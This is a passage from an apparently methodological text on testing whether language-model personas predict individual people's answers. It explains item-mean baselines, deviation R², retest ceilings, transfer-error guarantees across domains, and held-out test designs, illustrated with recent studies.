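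A similar mismatch explains why Park and colleagues' interview study reported much higher correlations than the follow-up did. Peng and colleagues note that the interview study computed each participant's correlation across questions. In its personality test, simulations built from demographic facts alone had a correlation of 0.73 with people's trait scores, but their mean error was 0.65 on a five-point scale, the same as from predicting the sample's average for everyone. People in general score higher on some traits than on others, so a predictor that captures this pattern can have a high correlation without telling one person from another.

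### How much of a deviation anyone could predict

A low correlation across people has two possible explanations. The predictor may be missing something about the person, or the deviations may be mostly random, in which case no predictor could do much better. Ahn and colleagues used the repeated answers in Twin-2K-500 to separate these. They split each answer into three parts:

answer = item mean + stable signal + noise

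The stable signal is the part of a person's deviation that appears on both occasions, and the noise is the part that changes. If Ana gives the park 90 today and 84 next month, and the item mean stays at 80, her deviation goes from +10 to +4. One pair of answers cannot show how much of the +10 was stable, but thousands of pairs can. Provided the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other and to the stable signal, the stable signal is all that the two deviations have in common, and so

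correlation between first and second deviations = (variance of stable signal) / (variance of deviations)

where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Across 49 items, answered about four weeks apart, the correlation was 0.612. Stable signal therefore made up 61.2 percent of the variance in deviations, and noise made up 38.8 percent.

A predictor that captured the stable signal exactly would have a deviation R² of 61.2 percent, and no predictor could be expected to do better. As with retest agreement, a person's own earlier answer falls short of this ceiling, with a deviation R² of 0.612 squared, or about 37 percent. The digital twins scored 5.28 percent, about a twelfth of the ceiling.

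Like any retest figure, this ceiling is distorted when people change their minds or remember their earlier answers. But they would have to remember an implausible number of answers for the true ceiling to be near 5 percent.

The stable signal has two parts. The person signal, as Ahn and colleagues call it, is the stable part of someone's average deviation across items. Some people, for example, answer high on almost everything. The rest is the question-specific signal, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. Ana's and Ben's deviations both average zero, so they differ only in the question-specific signal. In Twin-2K-500, the person signal accounted for 6.4 percent of the variance in deviations and the question-specific signal for 54.8 percent. The twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only about a tenth of the question-specific signal. People's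 own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent of the question-specific signal.

This result shows that the question-specific part is real and lasts at least a few weeks, but not that anyone could predict it from other information. Joan's earlier answer about the library tax predicts her next one well, but a predictor is most useful for questions she has never answered. Ahn and colleagues suggest that a persona can help predict the question-specific part only where the persona's contents relate to the question, which fits their finding that the twins did much better on policy opinions than on the other items.

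The model may also have failed to use useful information in the persona. To check, Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard method for combining many weak predictors, to the records behind the personas. For each item, the regression used other participants' answers to estimate how the records related to the deviations. Its deviation R² was 15.4 percent in Twin-2K-500, against 5.3 percent for the language model, and 9.0 percent in the follow-up studies, against 4.4 percent. So the records held more information than the language model extracted, although the regression had the advantage of being fitted to real answers to each item. Even with that advantage, it reached only a quarter of the ceiling in Twin-2K-500, so asking better questions at the start may matter at least as much as using a better model.

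The language model's small score reflects some knowledge of individuals. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the follow-up predictions to other participants in the same study, the deviation R² fell from 4.4 percent to at most 0.04 percent across 10,000 attempts. The score also rose with more personal information, from 0.1 percent with no persona to 2.2 percent with demographic facts and 4.4 percent with the full record. Different prompts and models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better.

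Making the predictions more varied did not help either. In the follow-up studies, the typical spread of predictions for an item was 63 percent of the human spread. Fine-tuning the model on the participants' earlier answers raised this to 93 percent but reduced the recovery of question-specific signal from 4.3 to 1.7 percent of the variance in deviations. The fine-tuned predictions differed from one another about as much as people's answers do, but those differences matched the actual differences between participants less closely.

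### The item-mean baseline in practice

Ahn and colleagues compared language models with an item-mean baseline in four data sets: the two twin data sets, a 2016 American election survey, and a collection of 210 social science experiments. In the last of these, they scored a fine-tuned model on 40 experiments that were not in its training data. For the baseline, they divided the participants into five groups and predicted each group's answers from the averages of the other four, so that no person's own answer contributed to her prediction. The item means in the example of Ana and Ben do include their own answers, which makes the baseline look more accurate than it is.

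| Data | Language model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | Language model's deviation R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Follow-up studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

Accuracies are on a scale from 0 to 100. Their exact definition varies between rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair. The baseline had the higher accuracy in every row.

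A language model with some knowledge of the individual can lose to a baseline with none, because the model also has to guess the item mean. In the follow-up studies, its average prediction for an item was off by 8.6 points out of 100, an error that affects the predictions for everyone. The model's slight knowledge of individuals did not make up for this error. A predictor that loses to the baseline may therefore still be using information about the person, and a tester needs the deviation R² or the correlation across people to find out whether it is.

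Few researchers have made this comparison. Among 52 empirical papers that use language models in place of people, Ahn and colleagues found six that compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of the six reported an item-mean baseline.

Park and colleagues provide the best evidence that a predictor can beat such a baseline. Their current analysis uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Most of these questions have a few fixed options, so the natural baseline is the sample's most common answer.

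| Prediction | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographic facts were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Predictions from the interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the rate at which people repeated their own answers when retested, which would not have been possible without knowledge of the individual.

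Park and colleagues also report correlations corrected for unreliability. The idea is that inconsistent answers lower any correlation, so one divides by a term for the inconsistency:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of answers × reliability of predictions)

Reliability here is the correlation between two rounds of the same measurement. For questions with ordered answers, correcting for reliability raised the correlation between predictions and answers from 0.64 to 0.74. The corrected figure is useful for comparing tests whose participants differ in consistency, but the uncorrected figure applies when someone acts on the predictions.

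The persona information was probably much more closely related to the questions than in the twin studies. The prompts included people's answers to the rest of the same survey, and the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten scored questions and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. The researchers had removed questions that closely duplicated an interview question, so the advantage did not come only from copying. But the advantage disappeared in five economic games that the same participants played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the sample mean for everyone.

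### When nobody has answered the question yet

A good objection to the item-mean baseline is that it needs people's answers to the test questions, which the predictor is supposed to replace. A company that has just written a new question, for example, has no item mean for it. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) leaves out baselines built from these answers for this reason, and calls them "oracle references".

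Jia and colleagues instead gave the model the question and its permitted answers without any information about the person. They used earlier answers from a panel of Dutch households to predict later ones, with 500 people in each test. In their test on the panel's regular questionnaires, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 percent of answers with no personal information, 50.7 percent with 34 background facts, and 53.1 percent with the fullest persona, which added a written profile and the past answers most relevant to each question.

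The objection is correct for new questions, because a language model's guess at the item mean is valuable when no other estimate is available. These guesses are fairly good, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and real item means across 133 items in the follow-up studies.

But the objection does not support a claim that the predictions fit individuals. The human answers are available during a test, so the item-mean baseline can show how much of a predictor's accuracy someone could get without knowing the person. Ahn and colleagues make this reply when they discuss the Dutch study. Human answers are also often cheap to obtain. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' average answer was about as close to the true average as the average of ten randomly chosen people would be. A developer who can ask a few dozen strangers a new question will usually get a better item mean than the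 twins provide, and can then add the predicted deviations to it. This won't work for an agent that has to guess how Joan would reply to a message from her brother, since nobody else has faced that choice.

A model can also beat the baseline without personal information just by using the persona to identify the respondent's population. If the persona reveals that the respondent lives in the Netherlands, for example, predictions may move towards the Dutch average and become more accurate even if the model cannot distinguish between Dutch people. A stricter test predicts each person's answers using the persona of someone else in the same sample. The swapped personas keep the information about the population, so any loss of accuracy must come from losing information about the individual.

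A further check compares each prediction with the generic answer, which the same model gives without a persona. In the follow-up studies, the twins' answers were closer to the generic answers than to the real person's, with average differences of 0.175 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1. Park and colleagues found that predictions based on demographic facts also matched the generic ones more often (75 percent of the time) than they matched the person (61 percent). Predictions based on interview and survey answers matched the person more often (73 percent) than the generic predictions (64 percent).

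### Using predictions to survey fewer people

Some researchers want predictions about individuals only so that they can recruit fewer participants. They collect answers from some people, use those answers to correct the predictions, and use the corrected predictions in place of answers from everyone else. Even for this purpose, getting the averages right isn't enough, as Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*

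They examined 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500 in which different people saw different versions of a question. In one, people chose between a safe and a risky option, described either as gains or as losses. The description shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, which is a respectable match. The researchers then removed the average for each version, T, and computed the correlation that remained across people:

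r(y − average of y in T, ŷ − average of ŷ in T)

It was 0.003. One could shuffle the twins' answers among the people who saw the same version without changing the average effect at all.

Even with unlimited predictions, the variance of the researchers' estimate can fall by at most a fraction equal to the square of this correlation. Across the 12 experiments, the median correlation was 0.028, so the typical reduction was below a tenth of a percent. The highest correlation, 0.26, would give about the same precision as adding 7 percent more participants. Predictions could replace a quarter of the participants only if the correlation were above 0.5. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins' average effect went in the opposite direction from the human one, so predictions can reflect some knowledge of individuals and still get the direction of the average effect wrong.

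### What to report

The scores to report depend on what the developer claims. The table gives a minimum for each claim.

| Claim about the predictions | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| They match average answers | Gap between predicted and human item means | The average from a small human sample |
| They match the spread of answers | Ratio of standard deviations, and the share choosing each option | The same figures from a second human sample |
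| They are close to each person's answer | Mean error or accuracy | Item mean from other people, same model without a persona, and retest |
| They tell people apart | Correlation across people for each item, and deviation R² | Demographic facts only, other people's personas, and the retest ceiling |

A report that makes a claim about particular people should include both of the last two rows. The baseline should also suit the score. For mean absolute error, the item median does at least as well as the item mean on the answers used to compute them. For options without an order, the equivalent is the most common answer. If a predictor gives everyone the same answer to an item, the correlation for that item is undefined. Peng and colleagues count it as zero when they compare methods, which is better than dropping the item, because that would reward a predictor for failing completely on it.

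If the model gives a probability for each option, the developer can use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probabilities and what people actually chose. Park and colleagues compare it with a reference that knows only how common each answer is in the sample:

Brier skill = 1 − (predictor's Brier score) / (reference's Brier score)

Suppose 70 percent of Joan's town supports a sewer bond and she opposes it. The reference gives her a 0.7 chance of support, so its squared gap is 0.49. A predictor that gave her a 0.4 chance would have a squared gap of 0.16. Over many people, a skill of zero means the predictor did no better than the overall percentages, and a negative skill means it did worse.

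The average error across everyone can hide poor predictions for unusual people, because most people are near the middle. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four language models fill in a personality questionnaire based on people's Facebook posts. Predictions made with the posts were not consistently better than predictions made without them. Errors were smaller for people with middling trait scores. For people with very high or very low scores, the models often predicted scores near the middle, or did well at one extreme and badly at the other. Di Cursi and colleagues therefore report errors separately for low, middle and high scorers.

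Some pull towards the middle is correct, however, because extreme answers partly reflect noise on the day. If 61 percent of the variance in deviations is stable, then among people who answered 30 points above the item mean, the best possible predictions would average only about 18 points above it. A tester should judge predictions for these people against 18 points rather than 30.

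## Why success on one set of tasks gives limited assurance about others

A score measures how well a predictor did in one domain, which is one combination of population, decision type and setting. The same predictor can perform quite differently in another. For example, Park and colleagues' simulations beat the simple baseline on survey answers but not in economic games with the same people, and the survey results alone gave no reason to expect this.

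A predictor's transfer error is its error in a domain not used to build or tune it. A test in one domain is weak evidence of transfer error unless several further assumptions hold. Tests in many domains can establish an upper bound on it, and the number of domains needed is easy to calculate.

### From "it worked here" to "it will work there"

Suppose a company tests a predictor on Ohio residents' opinions about local taxes, finds that its error is low, and wants to use it to recommend health plans to them. The company's reasoning depends on five premises.

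| Premise | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The predictor's error was low in the test | Enough test answers, none of which reached the predictor beforehand |
| The company will use the same predictor | The same model version, prompt and kind of persona |
| The low error came from something that also matters for health plans | Information about what people value, for example, and not familiarity with the wording of tax questions |
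| The test covered the people and questions that will come up | Similar cases in the test, or a predictor that extrapolates correctly to new ones |
| People with the same persona still answer the same question in the same way | No important change in circumstances that the prompt leaves out |

An ordinary held-out test supports only the premise about low error. It estimates how well a method will do on new data from the same distribution (Liang, 2025, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*). In this example, that means more Ohio residents answering more questions about local taxes.

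The model making the predictions can change without anyone at the company deciding to change it, because model providers regularly replace old versions. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), models received real respondents' survey answers and simulated their answers to other questionnaires. In three families of models, the simulated correlations between questionnaires followed the human ones fairly well. However, the newest of three Llama releases did worst on two of the three main measures, so a good result for one version may not hold for the next.

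The source of a low error is also hard to identify. If a test scenario appeared in the model's training text, the model may reproduce the published human answers, which would not help it with an unpublished scenario. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that researchers rarely check for this, citing a review of 53 studies in which only one compared language models' predictions with human ones on new scenarios. It also warns against assuming that models generalize as people do. A friend who can guess Joan's votes can probably guess some of her purchases too, but a model that predicts her votes may be using patterns unrelated to her purchases.

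### Changes in the questions and changes in the answers

The last two premises in the table fail in different ways. Let x stand for everything the predictor receives, which is the persona and the item, and let y be the person's answer. P(x) describes how common each combination of persona and item is in a domain. P(y | x) describes how likely each answer is, given that combination. If L(x) is the predictor's average error on cases of type x, then

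average error in the domain = Σ P(x) · L(x)

where the sum runs over all types of case.

In a covariate shift, P(x) changes, so different people or questions appear, but people with a given persona still answer a given question as before. If the test included every type of case, the company can calculate the new error by changing the weights, as in the earlier example of retired people and students. If the new domain contains a type of case that was not in the test, the company doesn't know L(x) for that type and can't find it by reweighting.

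A model shift is a change in P(y | x), the relationship between cases and answers. "Model" here refers to that relationship, not to the language model. Suppose the town discovers that its library budget was misspent. Joan and her neighbours have the same personas as before and receive the same question about the library tax, but many of them now answer differently, so the old error figure is out of date.

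Whether a change counts as a model shift or a covariate shift depends partly on what the prompt includes. For example, people may answer a tax question differently when their answers count as votes. If the prompt omits whether the answer is binding, this looks like a model shift, because people appear to answer the same question differently. Adding that detail can turn it into a covariate shift, because binding questions become a new kind of item. The developer still needs test data on binding questions.

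### Two predictors that tie in the test

Two hypothetical predictors forecast which offers Joan will accept. The first predicts that she will refuse anything that costs more than $50 a year, and the second predicts that she will refuse anything run by the town government. The test contains 50 town projects that each cost more than $50 a year and 50 offers from local shops that each cost less. A new domain contains 100 private health services that each cost more than $50 a year.

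| Items | Joan accepts | Cost rule predicts | Town rule predicts | Cost rule is right | Town rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test: 50 town projects | 5 | Refuse | Refuse | 45 | 45 |
| Test: 50 shop offers | 45 | Accept | Accept | 45 | 45 |
| New: 100 health services | 90 | Refuse | Accept | 10 | 90 |

Both predictors are 90 percent accurate in the test. On the health services, one stays at 90 percent and the other falls to 10.

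The two rules make the same prediction for every item in the test, so they would tie on correlation, deviation R² or any other score. Only an item that is expensive but private, or cheap but run by the town, could separate them. Adding another thousand town projects and shop offers like those already in the test would not help. The company also couldn't settle the matter by choosing the more plausible rule, because Joan's neighbour might be short of money, give the same test answers as Joan for that reason, and then refuse most of the health services.

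This is a covariate shift, because Joan decides the same way throughout. If she had changed her mind about the town projects, both predictors would have failed.

### Measuring transfer error

Economists face the same problem when they estimate a model of behaviour from one group of people and apply it to another. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to estimate how large the error in a new domain is likely to be. The analyst takes data from n domains, picks r of them at random, builds a prediction rule from those, and tests it on one of the others.

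Let S be the sample of people and answers from the new domain. The transfer error is the rule's average error on S:

transfer error = e(rule built from the r training domains, S)

Some domains are harder to predict than others, so this number can mislead. Suppose a predictor misses by 12 points in one new domain, where the best available method would miss by 10 even if the analyst fitted it to that domain's own answers. In another domain, the predictor misses by 6 points and the best method by 2. The second error is smaller, but it leaves much more room for improvement. Andrews and colleagues therefore define

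normalised transfer error = (transfer error) / (lowest error on S among a set of methods fitted to S)

This gives 1.2 in the first domain and 3 in the second. A value of 1 means the transferred rule does as well as the best method fitted to the new domain. The comparison slightly disadvantages the transferred rule, because the other methods are scored on the same answers they were fitted to. A third measure, transfer deterioration, divides the transfer error by the error of the same method refitted to S, to measure how much the analyst would gain by collecting new data and refitting.

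When the analyst builds each rule from one domain (r = 1), the errors fit in a square table, with a row for each domain used to build a rule and a column for each domain used to test it. The diagonal is empty because the analyst never tests a rule on the domain used to build it. Four domains therefore give 4 × 3 = 12 errors, and 44 domains give 44 × 43 = 1,892. Andrews and colleagues pool these errors and use their spread to forecast the error in a new domain.

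### A guarantee for the next domain

The forecast depends on an assumption called exchangeability. It means that the new domain comes from the same process as the tested ones, so that any of them could equally well have been the new one. Let τ be a number such as 0.95. Andrews and colleagues prove that the error in the new domain lies between the (1 − τ) and τ quantiles of the pooled errors with probability of at least

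2τ(n − r)/(n + 1) − 1

The proof is mostly counting. Suppose there are four tested domains and one new one, with r = 1. A complete table for all five domains would have 5 × 4 = 20 errors, and the analyst has seen the 12 that do not involve the new domain. Under exchangeability, the analyst's next error is equally likely to be any of the 20. The largest of the 12 seen errors must be at least as big as the 12th smallest of the 20, because no set of 12 errors from the table can have a smaller maximum. At least 12 of the 20 errors are therefore no bigger than the largest seen error, so the new error has at least a 12/20, or 60 percent, chance of being within that limit.

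In general, a fraction (n − r)/(n + 1) of all possible errors does not involve the new domain. If the analyst uses the τ quantile of the seen errors as the limit instead of the largest seen error, the probability becomes τ(n − r)/(n + 1). The same argument gives a lower limit. The chance of missing at either end is at most the sum of the two separate chances, which gives the formula above.

Andrews and colleagues had 44 groups of experimental subjects, and used r = 1 and τ = 0.95:

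2 × 0.95 × 43/45 − 1 = 0.816

The reported 81 percent interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the pooled errors. Its coverage is below 90 percent because the pool doesn't include errors from the new domain.

### How many domains a fixed predictor needs

A company that buys a finished predictor doesn't build anything from its test domains, so r = 0. If it takes the worst error it has seen as its limit, then τ = 1. This is an application of the result, not one of Andrews and colleagues' own examples, but it has a simple form:

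probability that the next error is no worse than the worst of n ≥ n/(n + 1)

Each of the n + 1 domains is equally likely to be the worst, so the probability that the new one is the worst is at most 1/(n + 1). The company has 50 percent assurance with one domain and needs nine for 90 percent.

Exchangeability often fails, because researchers test where it is convenient. Andrews and colleagues mention a set of energy-saving experiments whose sites had characteristics that were related to how well the programme worked. They deal with this by using a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely a domain is under the process that produces future uses with how likely it is under the process that produced the test domains. A ratio of 2 means that such a domain is twice as likely to come up in use as in testing. If every ratio lies between 1/Γ and Γ, then for a fixed predictor

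probability ≥ n/(n + Γ²)

| Assurance wanted | Exchangeable domains | Ratios between 1/2 and 2 | Ratios between 1/3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 16 | 36 |
| 90% | 9 | 36 | 81 |
| 95% | 19 | 76 | 171 |

If the ratios can be anywhere from 1/2 to 2, the company needs 36 domains for 90 percent assurance, four times as many as before. If the new use is of a kind the testing could never have included, such as treatment choices when every test domain was an opinion survey, the difference can't be bounded by any ratio, and testing more domains can't provide that assurance, however many are added.

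The company must also choose the predictor before it sees the results. If it tries ten prompts on nine domains and keeps the one whose worst error is smallest, it has used those domains to build the predictor, and the 90 percent guarantee no longer applies. The limit can also be large. If the predictor failed badly in one of the nine domains, that error is the limit, and the company has learned only that the error in the next domain will probably be no worse. With 19 domains, it could use the second-worst error as the limit instead, again with 90 percent assurance.

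### Counting domains and counting people

None of these formulas includes the number of people. Surveying more people in one domain gives a more precise estimate of the error there, but no information about how much the error varies between domains.

Suppose a company wants to estimate a predictor's average accuracy over many domains. It tests k domains with m people in each. If B is the variance of the predictor's true accuracy between domains and W is the variance between people within a domain, then

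variance of the estimate = B/k + W/(k · m)

Testing more people in each domain reduces only the error that comes from differences between people. If accuracy typically varies by 8 percentage points between domains and by 20 points between people, a test on 10,000 people in one domain would typically be off by 8.0 points. A test on ten people in each of ten domains would typically be off by 3.2 points, with a hundredth of the participants. *General Social Agents* (2025) applies similar reasoning to comparing two predictors in settings where nobody has yet collected data, and concludes that the comparison doesn't need a large sample of people in any one setting.

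Testing more people per domain can still help. A score from ten people is noisy, which makes the worst of nine scores look worse than it should. Larger samples also produce a better rule when the analyst builds it from the test domains.

Researchers can easily count too many domains. In Andrews and colleagues' data, 30 of the 44 groups came from a single study that ran in 30 countries. Treating each group as a domain supports a forecast about more groups of this kind, many of them from the same study. For a forecast about a new study, each of the 14 papers counts as one domain, and the guarantee for the same quantiles falls from 81 to 65 percent. Similarly, the 19 follow-up studies of digital twins by Peng and colleagues could give 95 percent assurance about a twentieth study by the same team with the same participants, but not about a study by a hospital.

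Questions can also serve as domains if the aim is to predict how a method will do on further questions from the same source. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) took this approach, comparing simulated and human distributions of answers to 235 survey questions. Every simulator did better than a benchmark of evenly spread answers on over 80 percent of the questions but did badly on a small share. An average over all the questions would have made these failures hard to see.

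### The risk-preference experiment

Andrews and colleagues applied their method to choices about risk. People in each of the 44 groups had stated their certainty equivalents for lotteries with two possible prizes, meaning the sure payment they considered as good as each lottery. For example, someone might consider a sure $40 as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing.

They compared two economic models with two flexible machine-learning methods. One economic model was cumulative prospect theory, which had four adjustable numbers and in which people treat gains and losses differently and misjudge probabilities. One machine-learning method was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree groups lotteries using yes-or-no questions about their prizes and odds, and predicts the average answer in each group.

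When the researchers built and tested the methods on the same group of people, using separate answers for the test, both machine-learning methods had lower errors than the economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The advantage was small, with prospect theory's error averaging 1.06 times that of the random forest. An analyst with data from only one group would reasonably have picked the random forest.

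They then built each method on one group and tested it on another.

| Method | Normalised transfer error, 5th to 95th percentile | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 1.02 to 2.62 | 6.01 |
| Random forest | 1.02 to 6.42 | 33.17 |

The random forest and prospect theory did equally well in the easiest transfers, but the random forest's errors were far larger in the hardest ones. It still beat prospect theory in about 35 percent of the pairs of groups, though seldom by much, and when it did worse, the difference was sometimes very large.

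The random forest fell behind mainly when the lotteries changed. In the 30-country study, nearly all the groups had valued the same 27 lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues used only these groups, the ranges of transfer error were almost identical for all the methods. People in different countries valued the lotteries differently, but this hurt every method about equally. Even if the random forest had picked up quirks of one group of people that did not apply to another, this could not fully explain why it fell behind.

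A simplified example from the same paper shows why. Suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3, and this is the only training data. A decision tree predicts $3 for every lottery. An expected-utility model, the other economic model, fits a degree of caution that also gives $3. If another group values the same lottery at $4, both methods are off by $1. But suppose a new lottery pays $20 with a 10 percent chance and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. The tree still predicts $3, while the economic model predicts just under $11 because it contains a rule for how prizes and odds combine.

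The full data fit this explanation. In three groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the odds varied. When the models were trained on one of these groups, the random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times when they were trained on one of the other groups.

The experiment is limited as evidence about preference predictors because none of the methods received information about the individual. Each method predicted the same value for everyone who saw a given lottery, so the results show how well predictions of typical answers transfer but don't test whether knowledge of a particular person does. The ranking of the methods may also depend on the subject. *Computational Methods in Economics* (Wu, 2026), a dissertation by one of the co-authors that includes a later version of the work, describes the evidence against flexible methods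 as "suggestive".

### Whether broad training makes language models different

A random forest built on one group has no information about anyone else. Developers train language models on text about a very wide range of people and decisions, so a domain that is new to the tester may be covered in the model's training data. Liang also treats language models as different in kind from earlier machine-learning tools. The risk experiment gives some support to the idea that broader training helps, because the random forest's range of transfer errors shrank considerably when Andrews and colleagues built it on three groups instead of one. A model trained on thousands of domains might do better still.

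There is good evidence that language models can forecast average outcomes in new cases. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), models forecast the size of experimental effects from the plans that economists had registered for their experiments. The results came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them. The forecasts were substantially better than predicting no effect or using the average effect from other papers. But a model that can forecast how a subsidy changes average behaviour may not be able to predict who will respond to it.

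The most encouraging evidence about individuals comes from a model trained on tables of data, not on text. In *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, Aguiar (2026) used a model that Google had trained on artificial tables, without adjusting it further. The data came from 1,000 American adults who had made 26 sets of choices with real money, covering eight areas such as risk, losses, and sharing with others. Each set was a list of paired options, and participants chose the row at which to switch from one side to the other. For each of 100 test participants, Aguiar hid all the choices in one area and used the model to predict them from the participant's choices in the other seven.

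The predictions missed by 3.54 rows on average, 17.4 percent less than the 4.29 rows for predicting the median choice. When Aguiar shuffled the visible choices among participants, the error rose to 4.55 rows. The improvement must therefore have come from information about the particular person that carried over from one kind of choice to another.

This result shows that such transfer is possible, but the conditions were favourable. Every task used the same list format, and the model also received 100 other people's answers to each hidden task, which would not be available for a new question. In a larger analysis that hid each area in turn for all 1,000 people, the model reduced the average error in seven of the eight areas, but the median did better in the eighth, choices between sooner and later payments.

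Broad training also seems to help much more with some questions than with others. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measure the help as an equivalent sample size. This is the number of local answers that an ordinary statistical method needs before it predicts as well as the language model:

N* = smallest N for which (error of a method trained on N local answers) ≤ (error of the language model)

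GPT-4 was given short personas of people in a long-running American household survey and asked to predict four facts about each person. The table shows the smallest equivalent sample size that the data support at 95 percent confidence, using a random forest as the ordinary method.

| Prediction | Equivalent sample size is at least |
|---|---|
| Owning or renting a home | 590 |
| Drinking alcohol | 41 |
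| Hourly wage | 17 |
| Smoking | 1 |

All four tasks used the same model, survey and style of persona. A tester who had tried only home ownership would have concluded that the model could replace hundreds of interviews, but for smoking there was no evidence that it could replace even two. GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones may do better on average, but that alone would not make the results more even across tasks. The tasks also predicted facts about people's lives, and preferences could show a different pattern.

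Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, fitted simple behavioural models to language models' own choices in some economic problems. The fitted models were substantially worse at predicting the language models' choices in other problems with an equivalent structure. The task was not to predict people, so this is only an analogy, but it is a reason not to assume that a language model will treat two similar decisions in the same way.

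So the figures for the random forest should not be applied to language models, which may have smaller and more even transfer errors. Showing this would take just as many domains, though, because the n/(n + 1) guarantee applies to any fixed predictor. Broad training can even make the guarantee harder to use, because the training text may include answers from the test domains but not from future ones. The two sets of domains are then not exchangeable, and the test errors will underestimate the errors in future domains.

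A direct test of the argument would measure the equivalent sample size in many domains. It would score predictions of how people's answers deviate from the item mean, using answers collected after the model's training data ended. Some domains should differ mainly in their people and others mainly in their questions, since new questions caused the random forest's worst failures. If broad training works as its defenders expect, the equivalent sample size should stay well above one even in the worst domains. If it is high for familiar topics but falls to about one for unusual ones, a good result on familiar topics would give little assurance about unusual ones.

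## Building tests on people, questions and studies the method has not met

Most developers start with one set of answers and hide part of it from the predictor, and the part they hide determines what a good score means. Suppose 1,000 residents of a town each answer 50 questions, and the developer hides a random fifth of the 50,000 answers. The predictor can still learn from about 40 of each resident's answers and from about 800 people's answers to each question. A good score then shows that it can fill gaps in a mostly completed survey. To test it on strangers, the developer has to leave some people out entirely while building it. To test it on new questions, she has to hide everyone's answers to some of the questions.

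### What each held-out test supports

| What is new in the test | What a good score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from known people | The predictor can fill in Joan's missing answers to this survey | Whether it works for anyone else |
| People | It works for others recruited in the same way, on the same questions | Whether it works on other questions |
| Questions on a known subject | It works on more questions of this kind and format | Whether it works on other subjects |
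| Subjects or studies | It works on more studies from the same source | Whether it works on studies of a kind the source never includes |
| Populations | It works for groups like the ones tested | Whether it works for very different groups, or for minorities within the tested ones |
| Dates | It stays accurate over the period tested | Whether it lasts longer, or survives a major event or a change of model |

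A method that passes a test lower in the table may still fail the ones above it, because each design withholds something different from the method. Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies on people whose earlier answers they already had, so they tested the method on new topics but not on a new pool of people.

The value of testing on new people also depends on the method. A fine-tuned model may have memorized patterns in the answers of the people it was trained on. For a method that only puts a persona into a prompt, everyone is new, unless the developer chose the prompt by checking how well it worked for certain people.

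"Later" test answers can be ones people give long after the persona information, or ones they give after the model's training data ends. The first kind tests whether the predictor remains accurate when people change. The second kind ensures that the model was not trained on the answers. A test can meet one condition without the other. For instance, a model released this year could have been trained on the results of a survey conducted a year after Joan's interview.

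### New people and new products at once

Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, held out both people and questions. They used 50 people and the 40 purchase questions from Twin-2K-500. Each question asks whether the person would buy a named product at a given price, such as 30 pouches of fruit juice for $9.43. They divided the people and products at random before reading any answers.

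| | 20 products for learning | 20 unseen products |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people for learning | 400 answers, used to build the method | 400 answers, not used |
| 30 unseen people | 600 answers, not used | 600 answers, used for the test |

A language model first read the 20 learning questions, without the answers, and proposed six traits that might affect purchases. For each trait, it collected the relevant survey answers of each of the 20 people. Deng and colleagues then calculated how much this evidence helped:

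benefit of a trait = average over the 400 cases of (accuracy with the evidence − accuracy without it)

The researchers kept two traits, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, based on just seven survey questions. They also compared two written rules for using the traits and kept the one that applied each trait separately. They made no further changes before running the test. The 30 people had answered the purchase questions twice, a few weeks apart, so each prediction has two scores.

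| Predictor | Accuracy on first answers | Accuracy on repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small OpenAI model with the full survey record | 57.3% | 55.8% |
| Same model with the two traits and the rule | 62.3% | 62.6% |
| Larger OpenAI model (GPT-5.4) with the full record | 60.5% | 60.8% |

The traits and rule raised accuracy by 5.0 points on the first answers and 6.8 on the repeated ones, and neither gain is likely to be due to chance. People gave the same answer both times in 85.0 percent of cases, so there was still a lot of room for improvement.

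The two sets of scores come from the same 30 people and 20 products. Their agreement shows that the gain did not depend on people's moods on one day, but not that it would hold for new people. The uncertainty ranges come from resampling the people while keeping the products fixed, so they indicate how the result might change with 30 other people but give little information about how it might change with 20 other products.

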